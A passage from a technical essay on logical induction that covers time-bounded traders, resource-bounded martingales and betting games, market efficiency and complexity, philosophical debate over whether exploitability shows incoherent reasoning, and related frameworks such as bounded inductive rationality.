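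Suppose a program writes one theorem a day, taking *n*² steps on day *n*, and the market underprices these theorems. The trader that profits from this has to track which of its earlier purchases may still be open, so on day *n* it writes out all the theorems so far, which takes about *n*³/3 steps. If traders were limited to a constant times *n*² steps, this trader would be too slow, and the proof would cover only theorems that can be written faster, such as in about *n* steps on day *n*. Under a polynomial limit the trader is fast enough, because repeating the work of earlier days only raises the power of *n* by one.

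Programs can also run one after another. A quadratic-time program can produce *n*² symbols, and a second quadratic-time program then needs about *n*⁴ steps to process them, which exceeds the quadratic limit. Lutz (2011), in *Resource-Bounded Measure*, arranges classes of growth rates in a series, each of which allows composition. Linear functions come first, then polynomials, then faster-growing functions such as 2 to the power (log *n*)². Linear time allows composition but not repetition, since doing *n* steps of work *n* times takes *n*² steps. Polynomial time is the smallest limit that includes linear time and allows both.

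Polynomial time also means the same thing on different kinds of computer. Consider a program that checks whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards. A machine with a single tape has to keep moving between the two ends, which takes about *n*² steps. With a second tape, it can copy the string and compare the two copies in a few times *n* steps. A linear-time trader on one machine may therefore be a quadratic-time trader on another. The standard models of ordinary computers can all imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so they agree on which traders run in polynomial time. (Quantum computers may be an exception.)

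Many of the proofs use traders that run in far less time than a polynomial limit allows. The traders that exploit incoherent limiting prices place the same orders every day, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that these traders need only about log *n* steps. The trader that buys low and sells high writes 3*n* + 2 lines, or about *n* log *n* symbols once each line includes its dates. Prices therefore converge to coherent limits even in a market that is safe only from quadratic-time traders.

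In the published proof, the trader that buys unproved sentences as their prices fall towards zero takes about *n*³ log *n* steps. It could reduce this to about *n*(log *n*)² steps by keeping running totals and waiting until day 2ᵏ before starting to buy its *k*th share, so non-dogmatism also holds under a quadratic limit. The theorems about lists of sentences do change with the limit, because the traders in those proofs need enough time to run the program that writes the list.

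### Linear, quadratic and exponential traders

The table shows which sentences a trader can settle for itself on day *n*, using the best methods known.

| Sentence for day *n* | Linear time | Quadratic time | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7ⁿ ends in 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The digit of pi at position *n* is a 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The digit at position *n*³ is a 7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
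| The digit at position 2ⁿ is a 7 | No | No | No | Yes |
| The digit at position 10^(10ⁿ) is a 7 | No | No | No | No |

The first row only requires counting the days in fours. The other rows depend on how long it takes to find the digit of pi at position *N*, which is slightly more than *N* steps. As before, a market can charge 10 cents forever for new digits that its traders can't tell from random ones. For digits at position 2ⁿ, polynomial-time traders may be unable to exploit that price, but exponential-time traders could.

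A stricter limit on traders reduces the computation needed to run the market, though Garrabrant and colleagues say the resulting logical inductors would be "dumber". On day 100, running 100 traders for *n*² steps each takes a million steps, or a thousandth of a second at a billion steps per second. Running them for 2ⁿ steps each would take about 4 quadrillion years.

The market needs more time than its traders, whatever their time limit. The previous section showed this for polynomial time, using a sentence Lₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. The same argument works for quadratic time. If a program could compute the price of Lₙ in quadratic time, a trader could run that program on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and always bet on the right side. Because it trades on so few days, the trader stays within the quadratic limit even though it recomputes its earlier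 orders.

It is unclear whether a market could avoid exploitation by quadratic-time traders and still run in, say, *n*⁵ steps. The published algorithm doesn't achieve this, because its search for prices is too slow. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a practical experiment with constant-time and linear-time traders in a narrow subject, using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices. They leave open whether the resulting market would learn logical patterns well.

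### Reading the market on fewer days

A market that is safe from polynomial-time traders contains one that is safe from exponential-time traders, meaning traders that take at most *c* × 2^(*n*ᶜ) steps on day *n* for some constant *c*. The forum post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* sketches the proof.

It is a theorem that any market no polynomial-time trader exploits can be turned into one that no exponential-time trader exploits. The new market's prices on day *n* are the original market's prices on day 2^(2ⁿ), so its first four days are days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 of the original. The deductive process is read on the same days.

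If one did, a second trader could copy it in the original market. Each day, the second trader checks whether the day's number *m* has the form 2^(2ⁿ), and makes no trade if it doesn't. Otherwise, it runs the first trader's program for day *n* and changes the dates in the formulas, so that a price from day 3 of the new market becomes a price from day 256 of the original.

The second trader runs in polynomial time because *m* is so large. The table shows this for *c* = 3, leaving out the constant factor.

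| Day *n* of the new market | Steps the first trader needs, 2^(*n*³) | Day *m* of the original market, 2^(2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2¹²⁵ | 2³² |
| 9 | 2⁷²⁹ | 2⁵¹² |
| 10 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 12 | 2¹⁷²⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

From *n* = 10 onwards, the first trader takes fewer than *m* steps. The same holds for every *c* once *n* is large enough, because 2ⁿ outgrows every fixed power of *n*. The second trader's program can handle the few earlier days with a table. Changing the dates lengthens the formulas by a factor of at most about log *m*, since no new date has more digits than *m*. The whole computation therefore takes fewer than *m*² steps on all but finitely many days.

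Both traders hold the same shares and pay the same prices. Between the selected days, the second trader's holdings stay the same while the process rules out more worlds, so its worst-case net worth cannot fall. Its possible net worth is therefore bounded below and unbounded above, like the first trader's. This means a polynomial-time trader exploits the original market, which contradicts the assumption.

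The argument also works for smaller limits. If no quadratic-time trader exploits a market, then its prices on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on form a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. For large enough *n*, a quadratic-time trader has time on day 2ⁿ to run a program that takes *n*ᵏ steps.

The choice of polynomial time therefore doesn't affect which limiting prices a market can reach. The price of a sentence tends to the same limit on the selected days as over all days. So if a market safe from polynomial-time traders can reach some list of limiting prices, a market safe from exponential-time traders can reach it too, using a process that lists the same sentences sooner. Conversely, any market safe from exponential-time traders is also safe from polynomial-time ones, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader. Allowing exponential time changes only how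 soon prices must reflect a pattern, and the difference can be enormous. Day 5 of the new market is day 4,294,967,296 of the original, and day 10 is a day whose number has 309 digits.

Good prices on the selected days don't guarantee good prices on the others. For example, every price could be zero on the other days, and a trader could then collect free shares of "1 + 1 = 2" on each of them. As the post notes, the original market's prices need not converge.

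### Betting on a sequence of bits

Complexity theorists were already using fast gamblers in the 1990s to study which sequences are random. In 1992 Lutz introduced resource-bounded measure, which uses such gamblers to measure how large a set of yes-or-no problems is. It treats a problem as an infinite sequence of bits, one for each possible input, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

A gambler bets on the bits in order and learns each one immediately after betting on it. The gambler's strategy is a function *d*, called a martingale, where *d*(*w*) is the capital the gambler has after seeing the bits *w*. At the odds of a fair coin, it must satisfy the averaging law

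*d*(*w*) = (*d*(*w*0) + *d*(*w*1))/2,

where *w*0 and *w*1 are *w* followed by a 0 or a 1. Capital can never be negative. The martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital has no upper bound.

For example, suppose a gambler starts with $1, stakes half its capital on a 0 at every third position, and bets on nothing else. If the sequence begins 110 010, the gambler has $1.50 after the third bit and $2.25 after the sixth. If the sixth bit had been a 1, the gambler would have had $0.75, and the average of $2.25 and $0.75 is $1.50, as the law requires. If nine out of ten bits at these positions are 0, every ten bets multiply the gambler's capital by about 19, so the martingale succeeds. If only half are 0, each pair of a win and a loss reduces the gambler's capital by a quarter.

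A sequence is polynomial-time random if no polynomial-time martingale succeeds on it. The martingale's running time must be polynomial in the number of bits seen so far, just as a trader's must be polynomial in the number of days.

Lutz also allows other odds. If *ν*(*w*) is the probability that a sequence begins with *w*, the law becomes

*d*(*w*)*ν*(*w*) = *d*(*w*0)*ν*(*w*0) + *d*(*w*1)*ν*(*w*1).

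If each bit independently has a 10% chance of being a 1, a winning $1 bet on a 1 returns $10, the same as buying ten shares at 10 cents each that pay $1 apiece.

Lutz gives an example of a fast gambler whose chance of success no program can compute. The gambler starts with 50 cents and waits for the first 1 in a sequence of bits. If *i* zeros came before it, the gambler simulates the *i*th computer program, one step for each new bit. If the program halts, the gambler stakes everything on the next bit being a 1, and then stops betting. Each step is easy to compute, but a program that computed the gambler's chance of reaching a dollar on a random sequence would also reveal which programs halt, which is impossible.

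The averaging law also implies that every martingale fails on some sequence. At every point, at least one of the two possible next bits leaves the gambler no richer, so choosing that bit each time produces a sequence on which the martingale never gains. If the martingale runs in polynomial time, an exponential-time program can decide the problem that this sequence represents. Therefore, no polynomial-time martingale succeeds on every problem that exponential-time programs can decide. This result is a simple consequence of what Lutz calls the measure conservation theorem.

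Martingales and efficient traders differ in several ways.

| | Martingale | Efficient trader |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | Fair odds from one probability distribution | Market prices, which may be incoherent |
| Answers | One bit at a time, in order, straight after the bet | Theorems in any order, after any delay, and for some sentences no answer |
| Effect of bets on the odds | None | The market takes the orders into account when it sets the prices |
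| What the test judges | The sequence | The prices |

Fair odds never allow a Dutch book, so a gambler can get rich only by predicting the bits. A trader can also profit from two inconsistent prices without knowing which sentence is true. The gambler's capital is a single number because each bet is settled before the next begins, while a trader's net worth depends on which plausible world turns out to be right. Since the gambler's bets don't affect the odds, a martingale needs no continuity condition and can switch abruptly from one side to the other.

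A martingale, like a trader, may take any length of time to build up its winnings. In *Sub-Computable Bounded Randomness*, Buss, Cenzer and Remmel (2014) add a time limit. For every *n*, the martingale's capital must reach 2ⁿ by the time it has seen *f*(*n*) bits, where *f* comes from a limited class of functions. Fewer sequences fail the test under this requirement. They construct a computable sequence that passes even though its proportion of 0s does not converge to one half.

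For example, a sequence might alternate between unpredictable stretches and long runs of 0s. A gambler gets richer in each run of 0s, but misses its next scheduled target if the next unpredictable stretch is long enough. If the following run of 0s is longer than everything before it, most of the bits up to the end of that run are 0s. A deadline on traders' profits would probably weaken the theorems about frequencies in the same way, since the traders in those proofs may have to wait an extremely long time between purchases.

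### Gamblers who choose the order of their bets

A trader can buy shares of sentences in any order. In complexity theory, a gambler in a betting game has a similar freedom. The gambler may bet on a late bit before an early one, and choose where to bet next based on the bits already seen, but may bet on each bit only once. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2018) describes it as an open question whether polynomial-time betting games can detect any sequence that polynomial-time martingales can't.

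The main result of Hitchcock and colleagues shows why the order might matter. It concerns programs that can look up any bit of a fixed infinite sequence, called an oracle, in one step. Bennett and Gill proved in 1981 that for a random oracle, with probability 1, there are problems that these programs can't solve in polynomial time even though they can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Hitchcock and colleagues prove that this holds for every oracle on which no polynomial-time betting game succeeds.

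For each *n*, one part of the oracle consists of 2ⁿ groups of *n* bits, and the problem is to decide whether any group is all 1s. A "yes" is easy to check because a certificate only has to identify one such group. For random bits, the probability of a "yes" is about 63%.

Suppose some fast program always answers correctly. If it answers "no" infinitely often, it does so after looking at only a few of the groups. The gambler can run the program first, looking up the same bits in the same order, and then bet that none of the other groups is all 1s. At fair odds, each win multiplies the stake by about 2.7. If the program answers "no" only finitely often, the gambler can bet on "yes" every time, and after the last "no" each bet multiplies the stake by about 1.6. The gambler splits its starting capital between these two plans and among the possible programs, so one wrong guess can't ruin it.

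A martingale can't easily copy this method because it has to bet on the bits in order. The program may choose which bit to look up next based on the last one, so the martingale would have to account for exponentially many possible lookups. Hitchcock and colleagues show that either answer to the question for martingales would settle a major open problem. If P and NP differ for every oracle that is random to polynomial-time martingales, then some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast solution, even with coin tosses. If P and NP are equal for one such oracle, then some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time.

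*Random Permutations in Computational Complexity* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2025) extends these games from bits to permutations, which rearrange all the strings of each length. The gambler bets on where each string goes. Its capital before a bet must equal its average capital afterwards over all the places still free.

With the four strings of length 2, for example, a gambler who stakes everything on the first string's place quadruples its money if the guess is right. Three places are then free, so a second correct guess triples the money and a third doubles it. A bet on the last string earns nothing because only one place is left. Guessing correctly throughout turns $1 into $24, which is fair because there are 24 possible arrangements. In market terms, the price of each free place rises from 25 cents to 33, then to 50, then to a dollar. The game's rules build in the fact that no two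 strings share a place, whereas a logical inductor has to learn such relations.

Their main result is that if no polynomial-time betting game succeeds on a permutation, then polynomial-time programs that can look up its values cannot solve all problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates. Bennett and Gill had shown only that this is true with probability 1 for a random permutation, without identifying any particular permutation for which it holds.

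### Prices that look random to fast traders

Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information. In one version of this idea, past prices don't help predict future ones. The usual explanation is that price changes are statistically random. In *Towards Understanding the Predictability of Stock Markets from the Perspective of Computational Complexity* (2010), Aspnes, Fischer and colleagues suggest that prices could instead follow a fixed rule and still look random to every polynomial-time predictor.

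In their model, each trader picks a strategy at random at the start and keeps to it. Each day, the trader applies the strategy to past prices to decide whether to buy a share, sell one or do nothing. In the simplest version, the price rises by a fixed amount if buyers outnumber sellers and falls by the same amount if sellers outnumber buyers.

Prediction is easy when there are few strategies and many traders. Suppose some traders follow the recent trend and all the others bet against it. If the price rises on a day when the trend-followers buy, trend-followers must outnumber the others, and anyone who knows this can predict the next move. In general, each day's price change gives a simple condition on how many traders use each strategy. Aspnes and colleagues prove that when the number of strategies is fixed and the number of traders is very large, a polynomial-time program can closely estimate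 the chance that the price will rise.

Prediction becomes very hard when there are many strategies. Suppose there are 100, and each is equally likely to have one trader or none. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of traders, and a predictor has to work out how many of the groups that fit the price history would push the price up. Aspnes and colleagues show that, as the number of strategies grows, problems of this kind are complete for PP, a class based on counting that contains NP.

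This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical stock is hard to predict. In a small version of the model, built to test how realistic the prices were, 20 traders switched between following the trend and opposing it. When the traders looked back two days, about a quarter of the price graphs looked strikingly like those of technology stocks, though this was judged by eye and this version has only two basic strategies. The model also has no traders who look for predictable prices to exploit, and such traders are what make a logical inductor's prices hard to predict.

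Philip Maymin argued in *Algorithmic Finance* in 2011 that markets are efficient if and only if P equals NP. Checking whether a strategy would have made money on past prices is easy, but the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the length of the record. If P equals NP, traders can search them all quickly. In the other direction, he argued that traders could encode an NP-complete problem in a set of linked orders, so that an efficient market would solve the problem by filling them.

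Both directions have weaknesses. A strategy that fits past prices may lose money on future ones, so finding it doesn't show that today's prices are wrong. A market that fails to match linked orders has not necessarily mispriced anything, even though matching them is hard, as the earlier results on all-or-nothing orders show. P and NP also concern how running times grow as inputs get longer without limit, while any actual price record has a fixed length.

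Logical induction avoids this equivalence by limiting the traders instead of requiring prices to reflect everything. Whether or not P equals NP, there are markets that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. But computing their prices takes longer than polynomial time, so their existence doesn't show that polynomial-time traders could produce such prices by trading with one another.

Svozil considers the opposite question, whether one trading program could profit in every market. He answers with a computable series of prices, described earlier, that moves against whatever the program does. His argument doesn't depend on how fast the program is, but a version with time limits follows easily. If the trader takes at most *t*ᵏ steps in period *t*, another program can generate the first *T* prices by running the trader once for each period, which takes about *T*ᵏ⁺¹ steps. So no polynomial-time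 trader can profit on every series of prices that a polynomial-time program can generate.

The method requires knowing whether the trader has bought, sold or done neither. If the trader's program only outputs better and better approximations of its position, a tiny position may be impossible to tell from zero. Svozil describes a trader of this kind that profits in at least one period on every computable price series with moves of a fixed percentage. But for each such trader, there is some computable series on which its total gain never rises above zero.

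Each of these series defeats only the trader it was designed for. No series of this kind can defeat every trader, because the price has to move in every period, and whenever a shareholder loses, a short seller gains. A logical inductor can resist all efficient traders at once partly because its prices don't have to move.

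## Is exploitability the right test of incoherence?

A reasoner who never bets loses nothing by having exploitable prices. If such prices are still a mistake, the bets against them must show a flaw in the reasoning behind them. Philosophers have long argued about whether Dutch books show such a flaw. Some of their objections are weaker when only efficient traders count, and others are stronger.

### Many properties from one condition

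Researchers studying uncertainty about mathematics often began by listing the properties a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of these from earlier work. They designed their algorithm around only two: a computer can run it, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten more follow from the efficient-trader test.

Some of the ten have already come up, such as coherent limiting prices. Another is calibration, which means that if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 30 cents converges, it converges to about 30%. The reasoner also expects its later prices to be more accurate than its present ones. Its probabilities given a new axiom pass the test for a deductive process that includes that axiom.

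An earlier proposal shows the advantage of a single condition. In 2016 Garrabrant and another group of colleagues defined "inductive coherence" by three requirements. The price of a contradiction must tend to zero. If a fast program lists sentences that each imply the next, their prices must converge. If the program lists three sentences a day of which exactly one is true, their prices must add up to nearly a dollar. These requirements are sensible, but a critic can ask why there are only three, since none covers statistical patterns such as the frequency of 7s in pi. Every logical inductor meets all three, although its definition includes none of them.

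The single condition that prices can't be exploited implies many properties that people had wanted for other reasons, which is good evidence for the test. But most of these properties hold only in the long run, and five of the 17 desired properties are missing or in doubt. A logical inductor doesn't become certain of a general law by seeing all its instances, doesn't run efficiently, and can't direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure how well it handles questions about what would follow if a theorem were false. They also think it only weakly explains why a new theory deserves credit for fitting old evidence, as Einstein's did with Mercury's orbit.

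It is also possible to pass the efficient-trader test. Hájek points out that a threat is no reason to obey a rule if it applies to everyone, whether or not they obey. For example, the fact that people who break a rule will eventually die is no reason to keep it, because everyone else will die too. The classical argument has this weakness in arithmetic, where no program can post coherent prices on every sentence. The efficient-trader test avoids it because Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm passes.

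However, as we saw with the sentence about its own price, a polynomial-time reasoner always fails against polynomial-time traders. This failure is unavoidable, so a fair test has to use traders with a stricter time limit than the reasoner's.

### Is losing money a fault in reasoning?

Hájek repeats an example by the philosopher David Christensen, in which the Thought Police torture anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Breaking those laws would then be unwise, but this wouldn't show that the beliefs were badly reasoned. A clever bettor seems to be the same kind of threat, and an easier one to avoid, since a person can refuse to bet. Christensen (2022), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that Dutch book arguments rest on a link between beliefs and preferences, and that preferences are not clearly a matter of good reasoning.

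Taken literally, exploitation is even less of a threat than a Dutch book, because the traders are programs on a list and nobody has unlimited money to lose to them.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms finds in Ramsey, is that the bets only reveal an inconsistency that already exists. In the earlier example, the reasoner prices A at 50 cents and "not-not-A" at 60, and so values one thing in two ways. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". A trader can profit from the gap, but the reasoner would still be inconsistent if they refused to bet.

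Explaining incoherence as two conflicting valuations works well for A and not-not-A but less well for other faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is not quite sure of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard about the proof. They have given one probability to one sentence, so it is hard to find two valuations that conflict. Hájek similarly asks whether failing to notice that two sentences are equivalent is an inconsistency or only a lack of logical omniscience.

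The efficient-trader test is easier to defend here because one oversight isn't enough to fail it. A reasoner fails by forever missing a pattern that a fast program can use. If the pattern concerns theorems, the deductive process confirms one case after another while the reasoner goes on underpricing the next. Ignoring that much evidence is a fault in reasoning whether or not anyone bets, but the fault is a failure to learn, and the divided mind is only one form of it.

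Exploitation involves infinitely many bets, which raises a further difficulty. Hájek describes a case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She likes apple, and any finite number of pieces is harmless, so each piece is worth taking. But if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. The three philosophers conclude that a rational person can be open to a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets.

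Most of the exploitation in earlier sections differs in that the reasoner loses money after finitely many bets. A reasoner who sells shares of a proved theorem for 90 cents has lost 10 cents after the first sale and $10 after the hundredth. The infinite run matters only because it shows the reasoner never corrects the price.

The trader who buys an unproved sentence S as its price falls towards zero is a harder case. After 100 purchases, the reasoner has received less than a dollar and owes $100 if S is true. But it thought each sale was fair, and by then it considers S extremely unlikely. Its sales could be defended on the grounds that it knowingly accepted a tiny chance of a large loss. The bets don't show that this was a mistake unless there is another reason to keep an open mind about S, such as Cromwell's rule.

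### Bets that guarantee a gain

Incoherent prices can also make money. If a reasoner prices both A and not-A at 60 cents, a careless bettor might buy one share of each for a total of $1.20. The reasoner pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not A is true. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". If a possible sure loss is a reason to have coherent prices, a possible sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to have incoherent ones.

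As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Hájek's solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Suppose a coherent reasoner values a $1 bet on A and a $1 bet on not-A at 50 cents each, and someone offers to sell it both bets for 40 cents each. It accepts and is sure to gain 20 cents. Both coherent and incoherent reasoners can then make sure gains, but only incoherent ones are open to sure losses.

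This solution doesn't carry over to a market where every trade takes place at the posted price. In such a market, neither side has a sure gain at coherent prices. The difference between gains and losses must come from who chooses the bets. Hájek describes a game in which an Agent announces prices and a Dutchman then chooses what to buy and sell. The Dutchman can guarantee himself a profit if the prices are incoherent, but no prices guarantee the Agent a profit, because the Dutchman can always decline to trade.

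But a market that trades with everyone also trades with those who lose money. For every efficient trader, there is an equally fast one that places the opposite orders. Suppose the market always prices a share at 90 cents for a theorem that the process has already proved. A trader that buys one share every day gains 10 cents each time, while the trader that sells one loses the same amount. The market breaks even on the pair, so the buyer's profit does not obviously count against the prices.

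The definition of exploitation resolves this by limiting a trader's losses. If each trader starts with $3, the seller runs out of money after 30 days, but the buyer can keep trading forever.

| Day | Buyer's gain | Seller's loss | Market's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| 100 | $10 | $3 | $7 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $3 | $97 |

In general, a trader that exploits a market needs only limited credit, while a trader making the opposite trades needs unlimited credit to keep losing. The trading firm in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives every trader a budget and a weight, so the market can win at most $2 in total from the firm's losing traders. If any of the firm's traders exploited the market, those winnings could not offset the market's losses to that trader.

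Hájek's objection is therefore much weaker against exploitation than against a single Dutch book. It would regain its force if the market could expect endless gifts from someone with unlimited money. Posting incoherent prices on purpose could then be profitable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes for ordinary betting. This is another reason to treat the bets as a way of detecting faults rather than as a prediction of what the reasoner will earn.

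### Are inaccurate prices incoherent?

Suppose a reasoner prices bets on a remote digit of pi, each paying a dollar if it wins. It prices "the digit is a 7" at 6 cents and splits the other 94 cents equally among the other nine values. The prices add up to a dollar, so a bettor who knows nothing about pi can't make a Dutch book. But if the reasoner does the same for a new digit every day, an efficient trader can exploit it by buying 7 each day, because about a tenth of the digits are 7s. The reasoner seems to lose money because its prices are inaccurate.

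The classical test counts any wrong price on a sentence that the axioms prove or refute as incoherent, so it doesn't distinguish incoherence from inaccuracy for these sentences. The efficient-trader test is more lenient, because it counts only errors that a fast program can keep turning into profit. "Incoherent" is therefore a reasonable word for the errors it detects in the prices of these sentences.

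"Incoherent" is a less suitable word when prices concern facts that the axioms don't settle. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the sentences could describe bits from a webcam. Suppose the webcam films a lighthouse that is bright in every third frame, and each day the reasoner prices "the next frame is bright" at 33 cents, treating the frames as independent, like tosses of a biased coin. These prices are coherent, since they come from a proper probability distribution and logic doesn't rule out a lighthouse that flashes at random. But the reasoner has failed to learn the pattern, so a trader who knows it can buy before each bright frame and gain 67 cents each time.

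A market can also post incoherent prices for a thousand days without being exploitable, so exploitability does not define incoherence for reasoners with limited computing power. It is better understood as a failure to learn from patterns that fast programs can use, such as two prices that keep disagreeing with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures a portion of good reasoning.

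One test can detect both kinds of fault because a trader doesn't need a general theory of the world. In most methods of combining expert advice, each expert has to predict what will happen, but a trader only has to spot one kind of fault. The market has to take account of what all the traders find.

### Faults that last forever

The test only sorts markets into pass and fail, and the results can seem backwards. A market that prices a theorem at 99.9 cents forever fails, but one that prices every theorem at zero for a trillion years can pass if its later prices are good enough. Under Hacking's weaker norm, a careless price would at least count as a fault on the day the reasoner posted it, and the arbitrage profit would show how bad it was.

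One reply is that any deadline would bring back the problem with programs that simply store the winning bets.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* also judges reasoners only in the long run. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say that no theory could give the odds at which people should bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. They ask only that a reasoner learn to do well over a long series of problems. If remote binary digits of pi are unpredictable, the reasoner must eventually treat them as even bets, but it need not do so at first.

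These replies explain why the test ignores finite stretches, but they don't make absurd prices acceptable. It is more reasonable to treat the test as one requirement among several. Another could be that prices obey the laws for "and", "or" and "not" every day, as they do in the oracle version of the algorithm. Passing the test is by itself weak evidence that today's prices deserve trust.

### Bounded inductive rationality

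Oesterheld and colleagues' own criterion applies to choices instead of prices. In each round an agent picks one option from a finite list, states an estimate of the reward, and receives a reward between $0 and $1. It never finds out what the other options would have paid.

The agent compares itself with a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each round recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. In the main case, the set contains all such programs that run within some time limit. The agent is rational in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense if it meets two conditions.

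- **No overestimation.** If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is its reward, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over the first *T* rounds must not stay above any positive amount, or keep returning above it, as *T* grows.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in those tests minus the total it promised, must then fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

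Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating zero, but it would violate coverage if any hypothesis reliably delivered more than zero. An agent that always estimated $1 would have no hypotheses to test, since none could promise more, but it would overestimate unless it earned $1 a round.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with remote binary digits of pi. Each round, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payment, which varies from round to round, and an option that pays $1 if a new digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Suppose the agent can't predict the digits and about half of them are 1s.

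| Recommendation | Promised reward | Record over many tests |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fixed payment | Exactly that payment | Stays at zero |
| Bet on the digit | 49 cents | Rises by about 1 cent a test |
| Bet on the digit | 90 cents | Falls by about 40 cents a test |

The agent can reject the first two hypotheses only finitely often, because their records never collapse. Its estimates must therefore eventually be at least 49 cents and at least as high as the fixed payment. The same argument works for a promise of 49.9 cents, and so on up to 50. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must actually earn this much. To do so, it must bet on the digit in almost all rounds where the fixed payment is below 50 cents and take the payment in almost all rounds where it is above. The agent can keep rejecting the third hypothesis, but only if it keeps testing it occasionally.

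This criterion works better for decisions that depend on what the agent itself will do. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents in this round and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes the second option therefore gets nothing. A logically omniscient agent that always took the better option would face a contradiction, because if it knew it would take the 50 cents, the other option would be worth $1 and it would take that instead.

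A hypothesis that recommends taking the 50 cents and promises a reward of exactly 50 cents always keeps its promise. By the same argument as before, the agent must learn to take the 50 cents in almost every round. It never has to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

An agent that used a logical inductor's prices to maximise its expected reward would have to work this out, and Oesterheld and colleagues say the approach fails for this reason. The agent could avoid the problem by sometimes choosing at random, but they don't think rationality should require that.

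In this theory, protection from Dutch books is a theorem instead of an assumption. Suppose that in every round the agent can refuse all bets and keep 40 cents, and that a fast program can identify this option. Then the agent's average reward must be at least 40 cents in the long run. The freedom to refuse bets was a problem for the classical argument, but here refusing is another option. The criterion is explicitly about practical success, so there is no need to explain how losing money reveals a fault in belief.

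Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion also takes less computation to satisfy. Their algorithm holds an auction each round in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward the agent gets by following its recommendation. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. If the hypotheses take up to about *t*² steps in round *t*, the agent needs about *t*² steps times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It doesn't have to search for prices that balance many traders' orders. Except in special cases, the agent still can't be as fast as its hypotheses, so it needs more computing time than they do, just as a logical inductor needs more than its traders.

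The tradeoff is that the theory constrains beliefs much less. The agent estimates only the reward for its own choice, and the two conditions do not ensure that its estimates for related sentences agree. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

The conditions for bounded inductive rationality are also weaker because they constrain only averages over time. An agent could meet them and still make a terrible choice in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, since these rounds become too rare to affect its average. A logical inductor can't keep underpricing easily listed theorems even on days that rare, because a trader can wait for those days and buy. Bounded inductive rationality is the better guide to choosing between options, but it can't replace exploitability as a test of prices.

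### Betting on sentences that no proof settles

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, keep the market but change what a share is. They object that the standard definition ignores the structure of sentences that begin "for every" or "there is", and that it is hard to extend beyond formal logic. They also object that it depends on a single formal theory and can't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would like the answer to be that traders who rely on the theory make a lot of money.

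Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh are partly right in their first objection, that a logical inductor gives us no information about how the price of "there is a number with property F" relates to the prices of its instances. Logic proves that if 3 has property F, some number does, so by limit coherence the general sentence can't have a lower limiting price than "3 has property F". But the standard definition can't ensure that the general sentence has a limiting price no higher than its instances justify. For example, the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" stays above zero even if no number encodes a proof of a contradiction.

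The objection about theories is stronger. The deductive process determines which worlds are plausible, and therefore what every share is worth. Traders cannot bet that the process itself is mistaken.

Checking a sentence on larger and larger ranges of numbers is not a reliable substitute for waiting for proofs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the sentence "there is a number at least as large as every number". It is false, but it is true of the numbers up to 10, where 10 is the largest, and of the numbers up to any other limit. A market that paid according to these checks would price the sentence at $1 forever.

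Their solution turns each share into a position in a game, based on work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The holder of "there is an *x* such that…" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for a claim that at least one of them works. The holder of "for every *x*…" must accept a finite list of test cases from an opponent. Play continues until the sentence is simple enough to check, and the share then pays a dollar or nothing. For example, if someone holds "for every number there is a larger prime", the opponent might pick 100 and the holder might answer 101. A quick check shows that 101 is prime and larger than 100, so the holder wins a dollar.

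A trader exploits this market if its cash has a lower limit but no upper limit. Shares it still holds are not counted, so unrealised gains don't matter and plausible worlds aren't needed. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the trader that bought "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" at ever lower prices would not exploit this market, because it could collect on its shares only by producing a proof of a contradiction, and no such proof exists.

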